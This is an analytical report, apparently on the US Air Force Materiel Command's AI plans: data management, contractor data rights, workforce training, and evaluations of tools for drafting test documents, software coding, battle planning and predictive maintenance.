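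A user or an AI system can get the data from its catalogue entry through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to request data from another. A gateway checks who is asking and what their role allows, and limits the number of requests. In April 2026 the catalogue was still a plan, and the department listed the lack of one as a technical gap.

Domains are to publish data products, meaning data that someone has designed for other people to use. For example, a depot's repair log exported unchanged is raw data. It becomes a product once someone has explained the codes, removed duplicates, stated how complete it is, and committed to keep improving it as users report problems.

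A product like that needs an owner, but the Department of the Air Force doesn't require a named one for each. It makes the domain responsible, and ultimately the Domain Principal. A general responsible for thousands of datasets is unlikely to answer a question about a blank column in one of them. AFMC could fill this gap in its own plan by assigning every product to a particular post rather than a person, since military staff change jobs every few years.

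### An illustration: predicting when a pump will fail

This example and its numbers are imaginary. Engineers at a depot want to use ten years of records to predict failures of a hydraulic pump on a transport aircraft. Mechanics at the bases log every pump they remove. The depot records what it finds when it takes each pump apart. A third system shows which pump is on which aircraft, and a fourth holds the flying hours.

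1. **Describe.** The people who run each system write down what its fields mean. They discover that "removed" covers pumps that failed and also working pumps that mechanics took out to reach something behind them. "Hours" means the age of the pump in one system and the age of the aircraft in another.
2. **Catalogue.** They publish an entry for each dataset, giving its dates, classification, known gaps and a contact. Engineers working on a similar pump for another aircraft can now find it.
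3. **Link.** The team joins the records by the pump's serial number. The bases logged 1,000 removals, and 800 of them match a depot report. Another 60 match once the team corrects entries in which somebody typed the letter O for a zero. The remaining 140 have no match.
4. **Check.** The team looks for impossible histories, such as a pump on two aircraft at once, and traces each back to its source. It also reads the depot's findings on the 860 matched pumps. The depot found a fault in 600 of them, and the other 260 worked normally on the test bench.
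5. **Train and test.** The team trains a model on the first eight years and tests it on the last two, because in use the model will have to predict the future from the past. It counts only the 600 faulty pumps as known failures. It also includes pumps that are still flying, since a model that saw only failed pumps would learn nothing about how long a good one lasts.

If the team had skipped the linking and treated every removal as a failure, at least 260 of its 1,000 examples would have been mislabeled. The model would have learned partly to predict when mechanics need to remove the pump to reach something behind it. It might still have scored well in testing, because the test data would have had the same error.

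The depot's findings also have to stay out of the model's inputs, because they are what the model is meant to predict and nobody has them while the pump is still on the aircraft. A model that used them would be useless on the flight line, even if it did very well in testing.

AI could do much of this preparation, including matching serial numbers. Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*, reported that the Air Force was already looking for companies to help it use AI to label data for its Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The Department of the Air Force wants automated labelling for every data source, and there is hardly another way to get through decades of records. But software can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. If a mechanic in 2017 logged only "removed", and the pump never reached the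 depot, the cause is probably lost. Someone should also check a sample of the machine's labels by hand, since one misunderstood code could spoil thousands of records.

### Old logistics systems

AFMC maintains old equipment whose records are scattered. Maintenance data for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, for example, sits in 60 disconnected systems, according to the August 2026 TechRadar article *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help*. The Air Force wants a single AI interface to all of them. The missiles may stay in service until they are 66 years old, or even 80, so organizing the records now could be useful for a long time.

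With 60 systems, it is also easy to see why the department dislikes direct connections. Linking every pair would take 60 × 59 ÷ 2, or 1,770, connections, and a software update at either end could break any of them. With a common standard, each system needs one interface, or 60 in all. Nobody would really connect every pair, but piecemeal connections still multiply quickly as systems are added.

An AI interface would make it easier to query all 60 systems, but it wouldn't settle which system to rely on if two of them gave different dates for the same inspection. The department settles this with authoritative sources, which experts have recognised as valid and which can combine several systems. Someone who knows the missile has to choose the source for each field before users can place much trust in the answers.

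Some old systems can't support an API, so the department allows units to upgrade them or use another reasonable, standardised method. That method could be a file that the system exports every night. A nightly file is cheap and good enough for predicting wear over months, but not for finding a spare part this afternoon. AFMC would have to decide case by case whether a system is worth upgrading, and a programme manager who expects to replace one in three years will be reluctant to spend money on it. If the replacement runs late, as replacements often do, the data stays inaccessible for longer.

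Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees the bomber portfolio, told reporters in July 2026 that getting reliable insights from old B-52 records was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Brigadier General William Ottati, his counterpart for transport and tanker aircraft, wants AI suppliers to explain where their data comes from and how they handle poor records. "If you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers," he said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Suppliers could fairly ask the Air Force the same about the records it hands over.

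### Classified data

The department wants its catalogue to cover every level of classification. This is difficult because classified networks are separate from ordinary ones, and moving information from a secret network to an unclassified one requires a review. An engineer on the unclassified network can't simply follow a link to a secret test report, and in some cases even the report's title would reveal too much.

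Linking records makes them useful for AI, but the combined data can be more sensitive than any of the original records. One record of a broken pump is harmless, but a complete, current list of every broken pump in the fleet would show an enemy how many aircraft could fly tonight. A trained model may also have to carry the classification of its training data, since people can sometimes extract that data from it. If AFMC added secret flight data to the pump model to make it slightly more accurate, mechanics without a clearance might lose access to it. The less accurate model could well prevent more failures because every mechanic could use it.

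The department hopes to ease this with technology. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that it is giving priority to automated multi-level security, which lets one system hold information at several classifications and show each user only what that person may see. Automation would speed up access, but it depends on correct labels. If someone marks a secret file as unclassified, the system will release it faster than a human reviewer would have.

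### Technical data that contractors control

The Air Force doesn't own all the data it would need to give an AI model. Under the Pentagon's standard contract rules for military equipment, the government's rights to an item's technical data (recorded information such as drawings, specifications and test limits) depend mostly on who paid to develop the item.

| Who paid for development | What the government may usually do with the data |
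|---|---|
| The government | Use it and share it without restriction |
| Both | Share it with other companies, but only for government purposes; after five years, the restriction normally ends |
| The company | Use it inside the government, but not pass it to another company or manufacture from it without permission |

There are exceptions. The government normally gets unrestricted rights in the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, whoever paid, but this doesn't cover detailed manufacturing information. Commercial products have separate rules, and the two sides can negotiate a special licence.

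The Air Force may also hold broad rights to drawings it has never received, if the original contract didn't require the company to deliver them. It can ask for them later, but by then only one company can sell them.

In the pump illustration, suppose the manufacturer designed the pump with its own money. The Air Force owns the mechanics' logs, so the depot can build a basic model from them. A better model might need the pressure at which each seal wears out, which appears only in the manufacturer's design documents. The depot's own engineers are allowed to use those documents if they have them. If AFMC hires an AI company, it will probably need the manufacturer's permission to share the documents with that company. The manufacturer may be planning to sell its own prediction service, which would give it a good reason to refuse.

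Manufacturers have a fair argument for these limits. They took the risk of developing the part, and a rival who saw the drawings could copy it without paying to develop it. If the Air Force insisted on full rights to everything, some companies would raise their prices and others would stop selling to it. But an aircraft may fly for 50 years, and whoever controls the data can charge for access the whole time. A sensible compromise is for AFMC to buy only the data its maintainers are likely to need, including for AI, while several companies are still competing for the contract. Its buyers would have to know what a model needs years before anyone builds it, and the department finds that knowledge of data requirements is lacking.

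When an AI company trains a model on ten years of Air Force repair records, it learns a lot from them. AFMC's contracts should specify whether the company may keep the model or use what it learned for other customers.

The Department of the Air Force's *Data Strategy* doesn't discuss these rights. This is a serious gap for AFMC, which manages many of the contracts, because a domain can't publish a product it has no right to share.

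### Is it wise to decentralise?

The best argument for a data mesh is that the knowledge needed to interpret data is held by the units that produce it. A central office in Washington would have had no way of telling that "removed" didn't mean "failed", and would have produced a clean, well-labelled dataset that was wrong. AFMC's work ranges from laser research to running bases, and it is hard to imagine one team understanding all of its data. Central platforms also cause delays, because one team has to serve every unit's requests, and the department's complaint about incomplete extracts suggests that this has already happened.

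Still, some units will do the job well and others badly, and a model that joins several sources is limited by the worst of them. For example, a prediction might need a record from each of three systems, two of them 99% complete and the third 70%. If the gaps are unrelated, only about 69% of cases will have all three records (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70). Even if the two good units reached 100%, the figure would rise only to 70%. No unit can fix this alone, and the unit with the bad data may never use the model that needs it.

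Decentralising also spreads scarce experts more thinly. The department says it has too few data architects and engineers, yet it wants every domain to run its own governance, set its own standards and curate its own products. The Army may be facing a similar difficulty. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reports that many units aren't built for the task. Funding is also uncertain. The department will pay centrally for the catalogue, but it doesn't say who will pay for the labelling, cleaning and interfaces needed to make data worth listing there.

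The design is weakest in assigning responsibility for data. In one passage, the department describes data domains as organisational units, which would let AFMC be a domain, but its definitions describe a domain as a collection of data about a mission area, which could cut across several commands. Mechanics who log the pump's removals at an operational base usually work for a flying command, while the people who repair it at the depot work for AFMC. If domains are organisations, the pump's history is split between two of them, and neither has the power to correct the other's half. If domains are subjects, such as aircraft maintenance, one Domain Principal is responsible for the whole history but may have no authority over the mechanics who enter the data.

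The chief data and AI officer is supposed to monitor whether domains follow the standards, which should at least reveal the domains that fall furthest short, but the strategy sets no consequence for them. A general who has to choose between repairing aircraft this month and cleaning up records for somebody else's model will usually repair the aircraft, and that choice is hard to fault. AFMC could make the choice easier by funding data work separately from repairs and by starting with the records its own depots already need.

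## How is the workforce to be trained?

AFMC's November 2026 plan covers workforce training, but its requirements are unknown, including which staff must train, what they must learn and by when, and how the command will check their learning. Two earlier commitments also apply to AFMC's people. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force approved a plan for hiring and developing AI staff, and in May the Air Force announced basic AI training for every airman. AFMC may just pass these on to its six centres, or it may add courses for particular jobs, as it has before.

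### The department's plan for AI staff

The department's chief data and AI office issued the AI Hiring and Talent Development Plan for the "Total Force", meaning active-duty troops, the Guard, the Reserve and civilian staff. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, the department wants to hire faster for essential AI jobs, find competitive financial incentives, and match candidates with high-impact defence projects. The matching may matter as much as the money, because the government will rarely outbid technology companies for good engineers but can offer them work they couldn't do elsewhere.

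Susan Davenport, the department's chief data and AI officer, intends to use special hiring and compensation authorities like those for the acquisition workforce, the people who buy the military's equipment. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) adds that the Air Force hasn't disclosed any pay figures. AFMC employs many acquisition staff, so its personnel offices probably already know how to use such authorities.

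The department proposes a "dual-track" career model to keep its experts, in which AI professionals could advance as technical experts without becoming managers. A good data scientist who wants a promotion often has to manage a team, and ends up handling budgets and leave requests while someone less skilled builds the models. Many technology companies created senior technical posts to avoid this problem.

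The technical track will be harder to set up for military officers than for civilians. Officers who repeatedly miss promotion usually have to leave, and promotion boards tend to value experience leading units. Unless the department also changes what the boards reward, officers who choose the technical track may have shorter careers.

The track would also be open to Guard and Reserve members with specialised civilian experience. A reservist who tests language models for a living may do unrelated work on her military weekends. Finding people like her should be quicker than recruiting from outside the military, provided the department keeps a record of its reservists' civilian jobs.

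The department's announcement of the plan contains no hiring target, budget or deadline.

### Finishing a course and proving a skill

The department also wants to stop treating a completed course as sufficient evidence of skill. Under the talent plan, it will ask for validation or proof, depending on whether a person holds or is seeking an "AI-aligned role". This is part of the department's wider shift to competency-based learning, which Walcutt, Walsh and Covas-Smith (2025) describe in *DAFMAN for a New Era*. Under this approach, people progress by showing they can do something rather than by spending a set time in training.

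The difference matters especially for AI. An online course can teach an engineer that chatbots invent facts, and a quiz can confirm that she remembers it. Neither shows whether she would notice an invented fact in a well-written test plan. An examiner could test this by giving her a draft with two planted errors and asking her to prepare it for signature.

Practical tests take a lot of work, because someone has to write them, mark them, and replace them once the answers get around. They also go out of date as newer models make different and often subtler mistakes. Testing all of AFMC's nearly 89,000 employees this way would take a lot of examiners, which may be why the department ties the requirement to a person's role.

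Who has to prove their skill then depends on which roles count as AI-aligned. Data scientists obviously do, but a contracting officer who buys one AI system a year might not, even though a bad purchase could leave the Air Force with a poor tool for a decade. If the department counts only technical specialists, it will test the people who already know the most about AI and require everyone else only to finish a course. AFMC could prevent this by listing the posts in which someone buys, tests or relies on AI, and requiring proof of skill for those too.

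The Air Force already issues digital badges that can record the results. According to Air Education and Training Command, each badge lists what a person did to earn it, who issued it, and when it was issued or will expire. Career field managers can use the badges to build an inventory of skills. The expiry date is useful for AI because a badge earned for writing chatbot prompts in 2024 is poor evidence that someone can supervise a team of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human help) in 2026.

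### Training every airman

Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force David Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted member, announced the general training on 8 May 2026 in a webinar for the Military Officers Association of America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reported that the training is meant to enable every airman to use AI in everyday work. Wolfe compared the opportunity to the arrival of desktop computers and email. The Air Force was still finalising the content, and he gave no start date.

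The training came out of an AI action team that Wolfe began to assemble in December 2025, within a week of taking up his post, after an audience question at a service forum. The team started with about 30 officers and enlisted airmen, with priority for those who knew about current developments in AI, and had about 100 members by May, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). A team that size can write a good course but can't teach it in person to the service's more than 300,000 active-duty members, so most airmen will presumably learn online or from someone in their own unit.

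Wolfe also described experiments in which AI prepares the paperwork for promotions and awards, while people still choose who gets them. Basic literacy should teach a board member who reads an AI-written summary of a sergeant's career to ask what it left out, and to read the full record when two candidates are close. She can do both without knowing how a language model works.

It is unclear whether the training for every airman has started. Some related training is further along:

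- Air Education and Training Command is adding basic data and AI literacy standards to all its core training, from basic training for recruits to the professional schooling that troops receive later in their careers, as Joint Base San Antonio reported after the command issued its August guidance.
- The Air Force plans to modernise basic training itself by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BMT 3.0*.
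- Staff can register for free courses from Google and OpenAI through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website for generative AI, according to Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education.

The first two will do little for much of AFMC. Most of its employees are civilians, and a civilian mechanic hired by a depot in 2005 never went through basic training and won't do so now. The Air Force sometimes includes civilians when it refers to "airmen", but Wolfe's announcement doesn't make clear whether he did. The department's talent plan is clearer because it promises basic AI literacy for all personnel. AFMC's own plan could explain how a civilian on a night shift will get the training and whether the depot will pay for the hours.

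The company courses are available sooner, and Google and OpenAI know their own products better than any Air Force instructor. But a supplier has little reason to teach people to recognize when a spreadsheet or a rival's model would do the job better. AFMC would still need to teach its own rules on what data staff may enter and who is responsible for the result.

### RAND's proposal for certificates

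In August 2026 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, proposed a more selective approach: the Air Force should treat AI as a readiness issue across critical career fields instead of leaving it to technical specialists (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). Readiness is a unit's ability to do its wartime job if ordered to. The label matters because commanders have to answer for readiness, while they can usually postpone professional development without anyone noticing.

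RAND recommends "just-in-time" training, which people take shortly before they need it, for officers and warrant officers in the Air Force and the Space Force. Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between enlisted troops and commissioned officers, and the Air Force brought them back in 2024. People would earn "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that build on one another over a career. RAND also sees the certificates as a way to modernise existing professional military education.

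For example, a captain at the Life Cycle Management Center might earn a certificate in how AI models fail before joining a team that buys software. Three years later, before managing a purchase herself, she could earn a second in testing and contract terms. She could earn a third, in redesigning an organisation's work around AI agents, shortly before leading an organisation. If she had taken all three courses as a lieutenant, she would have forgotten much of the material by the time she needed it, and the rest would have been out of date.

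A series of short courses with certificates suits a fast-moving subject better than one long course does. The main risk is that the certificates never lead to useful expertise. A captain's next posting may have nothing to do with AI, or her next commander may not release her for the second course. The certificates would also need to affect job assignments, or ambitious officers will put their time into something that does.

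RAND published the proposal in its Perspectives series, which is for expert commentary on policy, so it is better read as an argument for certificates than as a trial of them. It covers only officers and warrant officers, which leaves out the civilians who make up most of AFMC. There is no obvious reason the same certificates couldn't work for civilians. They often stay in one post much longer than officers do, so the command would get more years of use from each course.

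### An engineer, a contracting officer and a mechanic

A single basic course can't prepare everyone at AFMC, because different jobs involve different mistakes. The table below gives examples, not official requirements.

| Job | Likely use of AI | What the person most needs to know | A practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Predicting failures, drafting analyses, writing code | How to tell whether a model will work on new data | Find the flaw in a model that scored well in testing |
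| Contracting officer | Buying AI systems, summarising bids | What to demand from a supplier before signing | Choose between two bids, one of which rests on a misleading test |
| Depot mechanic | Looking up procedures, receiving predictions about parts | When to check the AI's answer, and against what | Respond to a confident instruction with the wrong torque |

The engineer needs the most technical knowledge. Suppose a supplier tells her that its model is 95% accurate at predicting whether a part will fail this month. If 5% of parts fail in a month, a model that always predicted "no failure" would also be 95% accurate without catching a single failure. She has to ask how many of the failures the model caught and how many of its warnings were false alarms. She also has to notice when conditions change, since a model trained on data from aircraft in dry Arizona may do badly at predicting corrosion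 in Florida.

Contracting officers don't have to calculate any of this, but they must know to ask for it. With advice from engineers and lawyers, they decide whether the contract lets the Air Force test a model on its own data before paying, whether the supplier must give notice before replacing the model, and who owns what the model learns. They also handle competitors' confidential prices, so they must know which AI tools they may use to summarise a bid.

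AFMC has trained buyers for this before. In February 2024 it took part in a three-day course that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office sponsored at the University of Dayton Research Institute. Dietrick reported in *AFMC's digital transformation efforts aim to unleash the potential of AI innovation* that the course covered how to understand, identify, buy and deploy AI solutions. Much of it would now need rewriting, because buyers in early 2024 had little reason to ask what an AI agent should be allowed to do unsupervised.

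Mechanics may need the least training but face the most immediate danger. If an AI assistant gives them the wrong torque for a bolt, the error can go straight into an aircraft. They must check the assistant's answers against the technical order, the Air Force's official maintenance instructions, however fluent those answers sound. They also need to know that their maintenance entries will train later models, so it is worth taking a few extra seconds to write "removed, seal leaking" instead of "removed".

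Managers could easily train mechanics last because few of them work at desks. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) argues that the department must extend data-driven decisions to the people who operate and maintain its systems. For AFMC, that means tens of thousands of staff at the Sustainment Center. An hour of instruction beside an aircraft, with a real fault and a tool that sometimes gets it wrong, would probably help them more than a day of slides about neural networks.

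### Does general training change how people work?

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published any comparison from 2025 or 2026 of how people worked before and after general AI training. The indirect evidence is mixed at best.

The department has tried something similar before. In 2021, according to Flack's *Data Literacy for All*, it added digital literacy to its foundational competencies for all personnel, alongside 23 others. Five years later, it found that people buying new systems still didn't know enough about its data standards. Staff may well know more than they would have otherwise, but one competency among 24 is easy to neglect, and AI literacy could be neglected too if nobody's job depends on it.

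The Air Force has also had trouble teaching new ways of working in other fields. It regards Agile Combat Employment, in which small teams move rapidly between airfields to avoid missile attacks, as essential in a war with Russia or China. Yet a RAND review found that the service needed to explain the concept better, align its training standards and address staff shortages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen Confused and Understaffed for Elements of ACE, Report Says*. Using AI is easier to practise than operating from a remote airfield, since an airman can try a chatbot at his desk, but he can just as easily return to his old routine after the course.

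People also need more than training before they can use AI. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will also take new doctrine and permissions. More training would do little to help a supply planner who already knows how to use an agent if it can't reach the parts database, or if her supervisor makes her redo its work by hand.

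AFMC could find out fairly cheaply whether its training works, because it can't train everyone at once. It could choose at random which supply offices to train first, then compare them with the offices still waiting. For example, both groups might take an average of 60 minutes to prepare a certain kind of order before the training. Three months later, the trained offices might take 50 minutes and the waiting offices 54, because the software has improved. The training would then have saved 4 minutes per order, and the better software the other 6. The command would also have to check a sample of orders for mistakes, since people who trust AI too much can work faster but less accurately.

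Completion rates can't answer this question. If 95% of staff finish a course, AFMC knows that its reminders work.

### Staff and time

Four hours of basic AI training for every AFMC employee would take about 356,000 hours, or what 171 people work in a year. That could still be worthwhile, since the average employee would make up the time within a year by saving five minutes a week. But office staff would probably account for most of the time saved, while mechanics would have to leave repairs to attend. A shorter course built around mechanics' own tools would take less of their time and probably teach them more.

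The Air Force had 61,437 officers on active duty in September 2025 and has requested 62,700 for 2027, about 2% more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026). But AFMC depends more on civilians, and in February 2025 the Pentagon announced a freeze on civilian hiring and said it expected to cut its civilian workforce by 5–8%. It is unclear how many people AFMC lost as a result, or how much any remaining limits restrict its hiring for AI.

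Losing experienced staff could hurt the command's AI work even if none of them are AI specialists. A mechanic who retires after 30 years may be the last person who knows what an old repair code meant, and a newly hired data scientist can't learn that from a course. AFMC could start by pairing its new AI staff with the people closest to retirement.

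## What does the command already use AI for?

AFMC's people were using AI well before the November 2026 plan. Test engineers draft documents with it, software teams write code with it, and maintenance offices use it to predict which aircraft parts will fail. The Research Laboratory also helps run experiments in which AI suggests battle plans. Officials often report how much time these tools save, but much less about their mistakes. It isn't public which tools have entries in CLARA.

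### Drafting flight-test documents

Before a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base, engineers write a test plan, a hazard analysis and several other documents, which can take hours, days or sometimes weeks. The Test Center now has a tool, the AI Flight Test Assistant (AFTA), that uses generative AI to write first drafts. Its developers work with the Department of the Air Force's chief data and AI office, according to *Jordan Conner*, a profile of the flight-test engineer who leads them.

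An engineer gives AFTA the reference documents she would normally work from and chooses a workflow, which is a fixed series of steps. She can also build her own without writing code. AFTA then runs in the background. The fixed steps are supposed to make its drafts more consistent than a general chatbot's, which helps when someone later has to trace the source of a number in a test plan.

The claim that AFTA cuts weeks to minutes comes from the headline of a Test Center article, which Air Force Materiel Command dates to 15 April 2026. The article, Cloys's *From weeks to minutes*, has two examples with times:

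| Document | Before | With AFTA |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for an operational test | More than 20 hours of manual work | First draft in under 2 hours, after less than 5 minutes of human input |
| Rough estimate of a test's size and cost | Several people working for hours | First draft in under a minute |

Each example is one user's account of one kind of document, and neither task went from weeks to minutes. The first user works for the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which isn't part of AFMC. The second is in AFMC's 96th Test Wing and built the workflow in less than ten minutes.

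The times also cover only the first draft. Engineers still have to review, edit and validate it, and Cloys doesn't say how long that takes. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to check and correct a draft that once took her 20 hours to write. AFTA would save her about 70% of her time, which is excellent, but less than the 99% or more suggested by comparing five minutes of input with 20 hours of writing. If the draft contained a plausible error that took two days to track down, AFTA would save her little or no time. The Test Center could find out how much AFTA helps by timing documents from request to signature, with and without the tool, and counting the errors reviewers find.

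AFTA is popular. By April, more than 800 people across the department were experimenting with it, and more than 30 organisations were building their own workflows. Government visitors to an AI showcase voted it the most useful application on display. People don't usually build workflows for a tool that wastes their time, so this is some evidence that the time savings are real, though not that the finished documents are as good as before. Christopher Hereford, who supports AI work at the Test Center, said that AFTA, like any other software, "is not a panacea."

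### Writing software at Kessel Run

Kessel Run makes software for commanding air operations and choosing targets. It is a detachment of AFMC's Life Cycle Management Center, according to Executive Gov's *Melissa DeLuca Joins USAF Kessel Run as Chief of Contracts*. It also belongs to the department's acquisition portfolio for command, control, communications and battle management. The center appointed a new head of that portfolio in July 2026, as Bennet (2026) reported in *USAF Names Brig. Gen. Joshua Williams to Lead C3BM Acquisition Portfolio*.

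The best-documented use of AI at Kessel Run is a training course. Blumenstein's *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery* describes how about 30 airmen and civilians in leadership and functional jobs learned to build applications with AI on 3 and 4 June 2026. They worked in teams sorted by experience, and some had hardly used AI tools before. Each team was supposed to start with a "user story", a short description of what somebody needs the software to do, and finish with a live application.

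Jeff Rodanski, the course instructor, said such an application would probably have taken four to six months to build two or three years earlier. His estimate draws on long experience of the work, but nobody built the same application the old way for comparison. The course also supplied the computing environment, infrastructure and on-site coaches. A team on a real project has to arrange these itself, then get security approval, connect to older systems and fix whatever breaks over the following years. AI may shorten some of that work too, but a two-day course can't show by how much.

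The course is meant to make Kessel Run's staff better buyers of software. Jennifer McBee, the deputy division chief, said that when a vendor quotes four months for a job, staff could recognise that AI might cut it to a day. The leaders who took the course may never write software for the Air Force, because Kessel Run had already decided to leave coding to its vendors instead of mixed teams of government and vendor staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'*.

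That is useful knowledge for a buyer, since some vendors will charge 2023 prices for work that AI now does quickly. But her limited experience could also mislead her if she compares her two-day application with a vendor's four-month schedule that is mostly for testing targeting software on a classified network. She would do better to ask the vendor for a breakdown of the four months and challenge the coding part.

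Other AFMC programmers use AI on old code. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Life Cycle Management Center team called DAFBOT uses coding assistants to modernise decades-old software. The Sustainment Center's software directorate is more interested in reuse. Its chief technology officer, Kurt Jarvis, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Air Force Software Official* that AI could help developers find trusted code the Air Force already has. The AI assistant searches the existing code and gives the relevant passages to the language model before it answers. Reuse makes sense for aircraft software because years of flying have exposed many of the old code's faults, while new code may have undiscovered ones.

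### MASH: AI for battle decisions

In May 2026 airmen and members of the Space Force spent two weeks in Las Vegas testing AI in a simulated battle. The experiment was called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. A Department of the Air Force team responsible for battle-management systems led it, rather than AFMC, in partnership with AFMC's Research Laboratory, the Space Force and the 805th Combat Training Squadron. The laboratory, whose lead for the experiment was Elizabeth Frost, built the "orchestrator", software that lets different companies' tools exchange data.

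Six industry teams and the squadron's own programmers built tools for three steps of a decision, which Henley sets out in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Suppose an enemy radar switches on:

1. The first tool lists what the force could do about it, such as destroying or jamming it.
2. The second ranks the aircraft, weapons or other means best suited to each action.
3. The third adds whatever else the mission needs, such as tankers and escorts, and produces complete courses of action.

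Each simulation combined three tools from different teams, so the experiment could not have worked without the orchestrator. The orchestrator's success is probably AFMC's most solid result from MASH. If the government can replace one company's tool without rebuilding the others, it depends less on any single supplier.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Battle managers did the work by hand before they had the tools. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had practised for a week by then. Developers also sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their complaints. Frost reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans during the second week, which practice could also partly explain.

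Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led MASH, said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the data were still being analysed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Research Laboratory then jointly led another experiment, which the department announced in September. Frost said that workload data, some of which the laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing analysed, supported the idea that airmen and Space Force personnel face similar decision problems. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no figures for workload or accuracy.

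Officials have published more numbers from two earlier experiments in the series, DASH 2 and DASH 3. The Human Performance Wing was a partner in both.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a complete course of action |
| People alone | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable |
| AI | About 8 seconds, 10 options, not all viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best system |

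The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiment, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Ten options is a little over three times as many as three, but Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported an initial result of 30 times as many. The two figures may measure different things. The number of options is a weak measure anyway, because a commander can use only a few and bad ones waste her time.

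As an example of a bad output, Claude said the AI could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without considering cloud cover, which can stop the sensor from seeing the target. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

The DASH 3 results look much better, and they measure quality as well as speed (Ohlund, in Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). But 97% is the score of the best system, in an event with seven teams, while 48% is the people's usual performance. A fair comparison would use the average for both systems and crews, or the best for both. The number of plans behind each percentage is also unpublished.

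The simulator couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays themselves. The AI had made mistakes involving weather in DASH 2, so a score of 97% is weak evidence that the developers fixed the problem. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3 as a sceptic, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. People judged the AI's suggestions in all these experiments, and Ohlund says people will also make the final decisions in combat.

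### Predicting which part will fail

The military has traditionally maintained aircraft on a schedule or repaired them when something broke. Scheduled maintenance replaces some parts that would have lasted years longer, and waiting for a breakdown can strand an aircraft at a remote base without the spare. Predictive maintenance uses data to replace a part shortly before it would fail.

The Air Force's main tool for predicting part failures is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. The Rapid Sustainment Office, part of AFMC's Life Cycle Management Center, developed PANDA with the company C3 AI and runs the programme. The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA* describes two methods. One uses AI to study records of past failures and forecast when similar parts will fail. The other looks for signs of trouble in aircraft sensor data, such as a valve that opens a little more slowly on each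 flight.

PANDA covered 16 types of aircraft in 2023, when the Air Force made it the official system for predictive maintenance. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* that it was producing more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, though the period is unclear and the count doesn't show how many failures were prevented. The programme office also says that its AI saves thousands of maintenance hours a year, but there is no published baseline for that figure, and a few thousand hours would be a small saving for a fleet as large as the Air Force's.

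C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* gives more detailed figures for the B-1B bomber. The company built 29 models to detect 11 kinds of failure, and says they have caught hundreds of failures and that 92% of the scored alerts were accurate. Engineers and maintenance managers can review the evidence for each alert before acting on it. These figures come from the company selling the product, and the 92% covers only alerts, so it doesn't show how many failures the models missed.

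GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found the same weakness across the armed forces. The Pentagon had issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but 20 years later the services weren't regularly replacing parts based on forecasts. Their examples of success came from limited experience, and they generally lacked measures for judging the results.

GAO made four recommendations to the Air Force. It closed two because the Air Force put the Rapid Sustainment Office in charge and updated its plan in 2023. The other two call for specific, quantifiable goals and regular monitoring of results on major weapon systems. The Air Force expected to finish the first by December 2025 and the second by June 2026, but as of January 2026 both were still open and it had given GAO no update. That is a poor record for one of AFMC's older and larger uses of AI. Depots and flying units already record every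 repair, so the Air Force has data for an evaluation.

Individual offices are also trying AI tools. John Sneden, who heads the center's propulsion portfolio, said in *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* that his staff use predictive software on the J85, T56 and F100 engines, but DefenseScoop reported that its use on the F100 had yet to begin. The F-16 office is experimenting with tools to identify the parts most likely to ground the jet, and the bomber portfolio expects to introduce AI for B-52 maintenance by mid-2027. In July 2026, officials said that most of the Air Force's AI work on maintenance was still experimentation or market research.

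The office for the KC-46 tanker uses AI to analyse documents for part of the aircraft's airworthiness evaluation and highlight anything abnormal for engineers. An engineer who reads only the highlights won't see a problem the AI missed, whereas one who uses AFTA reads a whole draft and can correct the errors she sees. The KC-46 office could check for missed problems by having someone read a random sample of the documents in full.

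### AI in the cockpit

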